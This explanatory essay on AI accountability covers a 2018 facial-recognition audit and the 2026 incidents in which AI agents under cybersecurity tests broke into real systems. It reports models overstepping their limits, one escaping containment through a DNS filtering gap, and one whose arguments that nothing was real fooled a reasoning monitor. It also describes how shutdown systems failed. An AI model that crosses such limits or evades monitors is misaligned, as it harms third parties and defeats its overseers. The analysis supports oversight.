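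For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
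| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. In August 2018, the two companies that were not named had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the first audit. This is quite good evidence that naming a company can push it to fix its product.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is not conclusive, because the first audit did not test their products. Those products might have improved just as much from an even worse start, though that seems unlikely. The companies named in the first audit also knew which photographs Raji and Buolamwini would probably use again, so part of their gain may have been specific to the test.

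In Johnson's study, workplaces improved when OSHA shamed a neighbour, but Amazon and Kairos apparently did not catch up after an audit of their competitors. Neither company had workers asking whether the same problem existed at their own workplace. The audit did meet the other conditions, since outsiders chose the test, newspapers reported a result that anyone could understand, and the companies knew that the fix was largely to train on more varied pictures.

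### Two weeks in the summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This raised the question of whether other developers' tests had led to similar break-ins, and Anthropic was the first of those developers to answer publicly.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to search the records of its own hacking tests, sees signs of internet access and stops all such tests |
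| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic informs its testing partner, Irregular, and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI reports a separate incident in a test environment run by Irregular |
| 5–6 August | The Information reports that a Meta model hacked another company in a test; Meta confirms it |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models, told they were in a closed simulation, had broken into real systems. One model attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database of several hundred records. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public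 library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

The incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so if Anthropic had checked 1,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. They would probably have stayed hidden until somebody had a reason to search every run, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

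Before 21 July, Anthropic had faced almost no risk of exposure. Afterwards, journalists, customers and security specialists were looking for similar cases. OpenAI's disclosure probably also made admitting one less damaging, because the second company to confess attracts less attention than the first. The prospect of shame may therefore give a company a reason to repair its faults, but also a reason to keep quiet about those it has already found. Anthropic's report commends OpenAI for publishing, which makes the next confession slightly easier.

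### The fourth incident

In August, Anthropic's staff were gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator, when they found a set that the company's first search had missed. According to Anthropic's later assessment, one of these records contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records of many kinds, and an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

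How the fourth case came to light is some of the episode's best evidence on whether disclosure changes behaviour. Anthropic found it because outsiders were about to read the records, before METR had examined anything. An agreement gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate all four incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents. In July it had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the models attacked real systems because a faulty set-up had misled them into believing that everything was simulated. The later assessment is more worrying. Researchers edited the record of Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the software package, to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but usually attacked anyway,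 giving up only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now says the models themselves had two faults. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The company admits that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had written.

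The July report came out quickly, but for some weeks the explanation it gave readers was too charitable. If Anthropic had waited until it was sure, the affected organisations and other developers would have gone without a warning. Publishing early and correcting the account later seems the better policy, provided the company does make the correction. Companies have less reason to publish a correction than a first report, because most journalists have moved on by then.

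The search also led to changes in practice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that Anthropic built while its hacking tests were on hold. It watches tests as they run, and if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old incidents, this live system caught them reliably. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing was real.

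### Meta and the shared testing company

Meta's disclosure was less voluntary. Citing people familiar with the matter, Mann first reported in The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had got into another company's systems and altered them (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). According to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi, Sultan and Dey), Meta confirmed the incident the same day and blamed a mistake by Irregular. Meta told Osmonbekov (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

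Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran the test environments in all of Anthropic's incidents, in Meta's and in the one OpenAI reported on 4 August. In these cases, a way out of them was already open. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against confusing the OpenAI incident reported on 4 August with the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents found their own way out.

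Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the public disclosures all stem from one problem in a single test scenario, and so are not really separate incidents. Irregular's engineers had given a fictional target a name that matched a real web address, in an environment with internet access. The company says it waited to publish until all the relevant customers had made their own statements.

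Security specialists were not satisfied with Irregular's postmortem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular gave no dates or total number of incidents, and Woodward complained that outside readers could not check any of its claims. Irregular had less to fear from the public than its customers did, because hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of it. It needs the good opinion of a few large AI companies, which already had the details.

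Customers may yet put some pressure on developers. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models, and that companies were giving security more weight when choosing a supplier. This is one analyst's impression from the week of the news, and nobody has yet published sales figures to confirm it.

### Why the order of events cannot settle the cause

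The table of dates cannot show whether OpenAI's disclosure prompted those of Anthropic and Meta, because it is not known what the two companies would have done if OpenAI had kept quiet. Johnson could estimate this for workplaces because many of them were near a factory whose fine had fallen just short of the cutoff. There is no comparable group of AI developers, since there are only a handful and all of them heard OpenAI's news on the same day.

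Still, there is a fairly strong case that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic gave the disclosure as its reason, started two days later and looked for the same kind of failure. It had no obvious motive to credit a competitor. But in July Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to search for hidden liabilities. OpenAI's news may have brought forward a search that would have happened anyway.

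The link is much weaker for Meta, because at least three other things could have prompted the same statement. Irregular knew about the faulty environment by 27 July and may have alerted its other customers. Meta may have discovered the incident on its own. Mann's sources may also have forced the company to confirm something it had hoped to keep private. Both companies' incidents stemmed from the same faulty environment, so they might have come to light at about the same time even if neither company had heard about Hugging Face.

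A company's silence is just as hard to interpret. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that Irregular also lists Google as a customer. The Record counted three developers that had announced an incident, and Google was not among them. Google may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, used different tests or not searched at all. As with New York City's law on hiring software, outsiders could tell these cases apart only if companies also had to report finding nothing.

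Better evidence would need more cases, including some that other developers had not heard about. California's confidential incident reports could provide them. Researchers with access to the reports could match failures that companies had also made public with similar failures reported only to the state, and count how many other developers searched for the same fault within 30 days. This would provide a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because companies choose which failures to publish.

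## Who can turn a visible failure into a correction

Anthropic searched its test records voluntarily in July 2026. If a company would rather not correct a failure, someone else has to compel it to, and most people who hear about failures can only ask questions.

### Having to explain and facing a consequence

Answerability, the duty to explain a decision, becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to a consequence. In the process the political scientist Mark Bovens described in 2007, an organisation explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum questions the organisation and judges its conduct, and the organisation may then face consequences.

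A company that expects a fine for a misleading answer will take care over its answers, even if the regulator has never fined anyone. But if nobody can do anything about a bad answer, the easiest option for the company is to reply politely and leave out the awkward parts.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe another way a company can end up with answerability alone. It can record every objection faithfully, but only after it has made the decision. The record proves that somebody dissented, although the dissent could not have changed the decision.

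### Letters from officials

On 3 August 2026, 13 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any staff complaints about safeguards, and to make sure that no employee suffered for whistleblowing. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it had such tests under control.

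The letter was not a court order, so a state that wanted to stop the tests would have to sue and prove that OpenAI had broken a law. The attorneys general thought it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but these do not fit the facts well. Consumer law mostly concerns how a company treats its customers, and the agents attacked another business during an internal test. The letter's demand to keep records carried the clearest penalty, because a judge can punish a company that destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit.

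A week later, 29 House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent their own letter, asking OpenAI to publish its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Several questions covered the staff conduct that METR and Redwood's investigation left out. They asked whether anyone had warned the company, which rules governed reporting an incident to its leaders, and whether staff had followed those rules. The lawmakers also asked what OpenAI still did not know.

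OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing the logs. Rep. Greg Casar, who had also written to Anthropic, told both companies on 2 September that their responses were insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September. By late October, House Democrats were writing to OpenAI again, with 11 more sets of questions.

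The lawmakers could do little but keep asking, because their party was in the minority and could not force anyone to testify. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, could bring the chief executives before the House under oath.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was better placed to press for a correction because he chaired a subcommittee and could call hearings. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due on 1 October, and called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. A spokesperson replied to both that the company had investigated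 extensively and published a detailed report.

Congress as a whole has far more power because it could write binding rules. But ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed over the years, although members of both parties want more safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made large changes during these months.

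| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late July | OpenAI halts frontier models in its research clusters if they can run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restores the work in stages |
| 18 August | It announces that it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts its largest run |
| 20 September | A research model escapes a restricted training environment, and OpenAI begins a second pause |
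| 1 October | The second pause ends |
| 23 October | OpenAI describes new offline environments for training and testing |
| 18 November | It sets out its controls for every stage from training to release |

The first halt came before either letter. By 28 July, Altman had also said on a podcast that OpenAI had paused training, so officials cannot take credit for that decision. They may have influenced how long the restrictions lasted, but journalists, customers and OpenAI's own staff were also pressing the company.

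In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributes the August measures to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its Astra model could be critically dangerous at hacking. But Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

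OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, so a test that uses $1 million of computing power needs another $200,000 for monitoring. No law set that figure, and OpenAI also delayed some of its most valuable research. This is good evidence that a company can correct itself without an outside order, even when doing so is expensive and delays research.

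The September escape was an early test of the new system. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to query a chatbot on the internet. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

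This took less than the five and a half hours in July, but still far more than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts.

OpenAI's next repair addressed this weakness. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The models also stop if the system breaks down, whereas in September a broken shutdown let the model carry on. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene, so a faster shutdown would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff let the test continue.

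The other main reform is to require developers to justify a training run in advance. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that, by November, a model also had to pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

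Safety cases require the people who want to proceed to show that it is safe, whereas the Challenger engineers were expected to show that launching was unsafe. They work best when the reviewer is free to say no. A nuclear regulator can reject an operator's safety case and keep the plant closed, but a reviewer inside an AI company depends on its executives to accept a refusal.

### What outsiders asked for and what they could confirm

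| What officials asked for | What OpenAI did | What outsiders could confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop advanced hacking tests until they are under control | Paused some work and resumed it in stages | Two outside researchers attacked its monitoring system and found new weaknesses |
| Publish the logs | Published a 37-page report without them | METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts |
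| Protect employees who report problems | Dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons it says were unrelated to safety concerns | The dismissals, but not the reasons |
| Keep the September pause until independent oversight exists | Ended the pause on 1 October | Very little about what had stopped or restarted |

The last request shows how little officials could see. Constantin reports that the 20 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI on 29 October wanted it to maintain its pause. OpenAI said in November that the pause had ended four weeks before that letter. Some work may still have been on hold, but the lawmakers seem not to have known that the main pause was over.

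A training pause is hard to observe from outside because a data centre looks much the same whichever model it runs. A legislator who secures a promise to pause has to trust the company to report any breach, unless the legislator has a right to inspect the company's computing records.

Officials can also hear of an incident long after they could have acted on it. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but authorities received no notice until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records, but the Australian government could not check that claim, or look for similar intrusions, while the evidence was fresh.

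### The attorneys general with a contract

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have much more power over OpenAI than those of the 15 states that wrote in August. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

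OpenAI needed both offices not to object to its restructuring, and they used this to obtain 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. One considerably strengthens the Safety and Security Committee by letting it halt a release even if the model passes all of OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so the company cannot avoid a halt by setting lenient thresholds. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes.

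But the two offices had the most bargaining power before they approved the deal, because they could withhold approval without proving that OpenAI had done anything wrong. Now they would have to show that it had broken a specific term, which is much easier for some terms than for others.

Anyone can count, for example, how many of OpenAI's foundation directors do not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second such director, and in September Not For Private Gain reported that it did not yet have one. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

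The requirement to consider only the mission in safety decisions is far harder to enforce, because a breach would depend on the directors' reasons. The same decision to resume testing complied if they made it because they believed testing was safe, but not if they made it to meet a launch date. The executives' reported reply to the two employees who warned them about poor monitoring would be valuable evidence, but the requirement binds the directors, so the state would also have to show that they shared the executives' reasoning.

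The attorneys general may regain some bargaining power if OpenAI sells shares to the public. A public offering would probably require changes in governance, and therefore advance notice to Delaware. The company would also have a strong reason to settle any dispute quickly, because investors dislike buying shares in a company facing a lawsuit over who controls its board.

### Fines in California and Europe

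Critics have claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53, which California's attorney general enforces, by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without following its own safety framework. Casar and colleagues set out the complaint in one of their 23 questions. OpenAI had rated a model as high-risk for cyberattacks but left out the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework prescribed because, it reasoned, the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Yet in the same month it acknowledged having no robust tests for that ability.

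The case depends partly on what a company must do when it doesn't know whether a model has autonomy. If it must add the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks autonomy, OpenAI should have added them. If it must add them only after it has found autonomy, weak tests helped OpenAI avoid the obligation.

OpenAI did not publish its narrower legal framework until May, so critics can argue that in February the law required it to follow the Preparedness Framework. The same conduct later in the year would be harder to punish, because the newer document promises less. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the breach as something "some have claimed", which suggests that no official ruling had settled the matter.

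Even a successful case would cost OpenAI little directly. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while experts in Forlini's report estimate that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would hurt the company more than the fine, because customers and future investors would read about it.

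Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It has been able to use these powers on general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will enforce the rules.

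The power to withdraw a model would also have had little effect on most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because about 95% of them ran on an internal model that OpenAI said it never intended to release.

### What a lawsuit can do

Courts have the strongest tools, since they can order witnesses to testify, award damages and forbid conduct. But they act only when somebody with the right to sue brings a case.

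*Musk v. Altman* shows how uneven the results can be. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued over its move away from its original nonprofit form. The May 2026 verdict left the restructured company in place, with Altman still in charge. For outsiders interested in safety, the trial's main benefit was Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed releases, though obtaining it was not the aim of the lawsuit.

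A company harmed by an AI agent could sue for negligence. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a series of hacking tests uses $10 million of computing power, so monitors would cost $2 million at OpenAI's rate. Leaving them out would be negligent if they would prevent a 5% chance of a $60 million break-in, an expected harm of $3 million, but not if the break-in would cost only $20 million, an expected harm of $1 million.

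This rule gives companies a reason to take care even when no regulator has foreseen the danger. But a victim has to come forward, and Hugging Face had reasons to prefer cooperation. It works with AI developers every day, and OpenAI's first announcement presented the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident.

The threat of damages also weakens as the harm grows. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it. Its owners therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, and a court could not remedy the harm afterwards.

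### Investors, customers and staff

Investors can vote, sue or sell. At Anthropic the founders outvote them, and only those with very large, long-held stakes can sue the trustees, so most can only sell. Customers can also leave, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported that their models broke into real systems, so a customer who leaves one of them over this has few leading suppliers without a similar record to switch to.

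Employees have more power if they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed the board's dismissal of the chief executive within days, which no regulator or shareholder has matched. But it is uncertain whether as many would risk their shares over a missing monitor, because most would need to agree that the fault was serious and few would have seen the evidence.

Critics outside a company can try to influence all three groups at once. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and had dropped its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

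The statement was well timed, because investors were about to make a decision that it might affect. The sale still raised about $117 billion. One weakness of the campaign was that its signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and no single change at Anthropic would satisfy both. Anthropic announced twelve days later that it would delay its next large training run, but there is no evidence that the critics influenced the delay.

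### When a correction helps a competitor

Some corrections are so expensive that a company may refuse to make them unless its competitors do the same. Suppose two developers have the same fault in their models, and it will cost each developer an expected $1 billion in later damage unless that developer stops for three months to repair it. If both stop, each loses $0.5 billion in delayed sales. If only one stops, it loses $3 billion to its competitor. The table shows the result for one developer.

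| | The competitor stops | The competitor carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company stops | −$0.5 billion | −$3 billion |
| The company carries on | +$2 billion | −$1 billion |

Whatever the competitor does, the company is better off carrying on. The competitor faces the same choice, so both carry on and lose $1 billion each. If both stopped, each would lose only $500 million. A fine would change this only if it exceeded $2.5 billion, which is 2,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

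The problem disappears if the repair is quick. If it takes three days, stopping alone costs a company about $0.1 billion, and each company would make the repair regardless of what the other does. This may explain why OpenAI could add monitors and rebuild its test environments without waiting for anyone, while neither it nor Anthropic stopped developing more capable models.

Their disagreement in August fits the same pattern. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, and that both companies were heading towards stock market listings. Anthropic may have believed its own argument, but its confidence was premature, since its staff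 came across the records of the fourth break-in that same month.

Companies could agree to stop together, but competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government could require every company to pause without that risk. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by developers together with government measures that change their incentives. The company promised to publish specific proposals on pacing later.

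A company like the one in the example has a good reason to ask for such a rule, since it would gain from stopping if its competitor had to stop as well. But a company that expected no rule to pass could make the same request without expecting to have to stop. One sign of sincerity would be a detailed plan for keeping a promise the company has already made. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by this promise and to explain how it would keep it.

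National rules leave the same problem between countries. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that, in Amodei's view, the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. They answer that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. However, a training run is much easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors can count.

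### Stopping one incident

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned against taking comfort from the end of the July incident. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

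Most of OpenAI's repairs concern the environment. They isolate models from the internet, watch them more closely and stop them faster. These repairs can work well against a known escape route, but a more capable model may find another. The September model did so less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI then set its strongest models to attack its new offline environments, and that they found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for OpenAI to find these routes in its own tests, but the attacking models were only as capable as its current ones.

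Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected established rules of corporate liability. They have a point about July, when people at OpenAI had seen warnings and could have stopped the tests. The panel itself named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But holding the company liable would not remove a model's tendency to get round its restrictions, and engineers do not yet know how to reliably train that tendency away.

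After the September escape, OpenAI tried to correct the model as well as its surroundings. It abandoned that model's training and planned a new run with further changes to alignment. If the new model behaved well in a sealed environment, that would be only weak evidence that the correction had worked, because the model might not have found a way out. Deliberately leaving an opening and seeing whether the model used it would provide stronger evidence, though a model that recognised the test might behave well only while it lasted.
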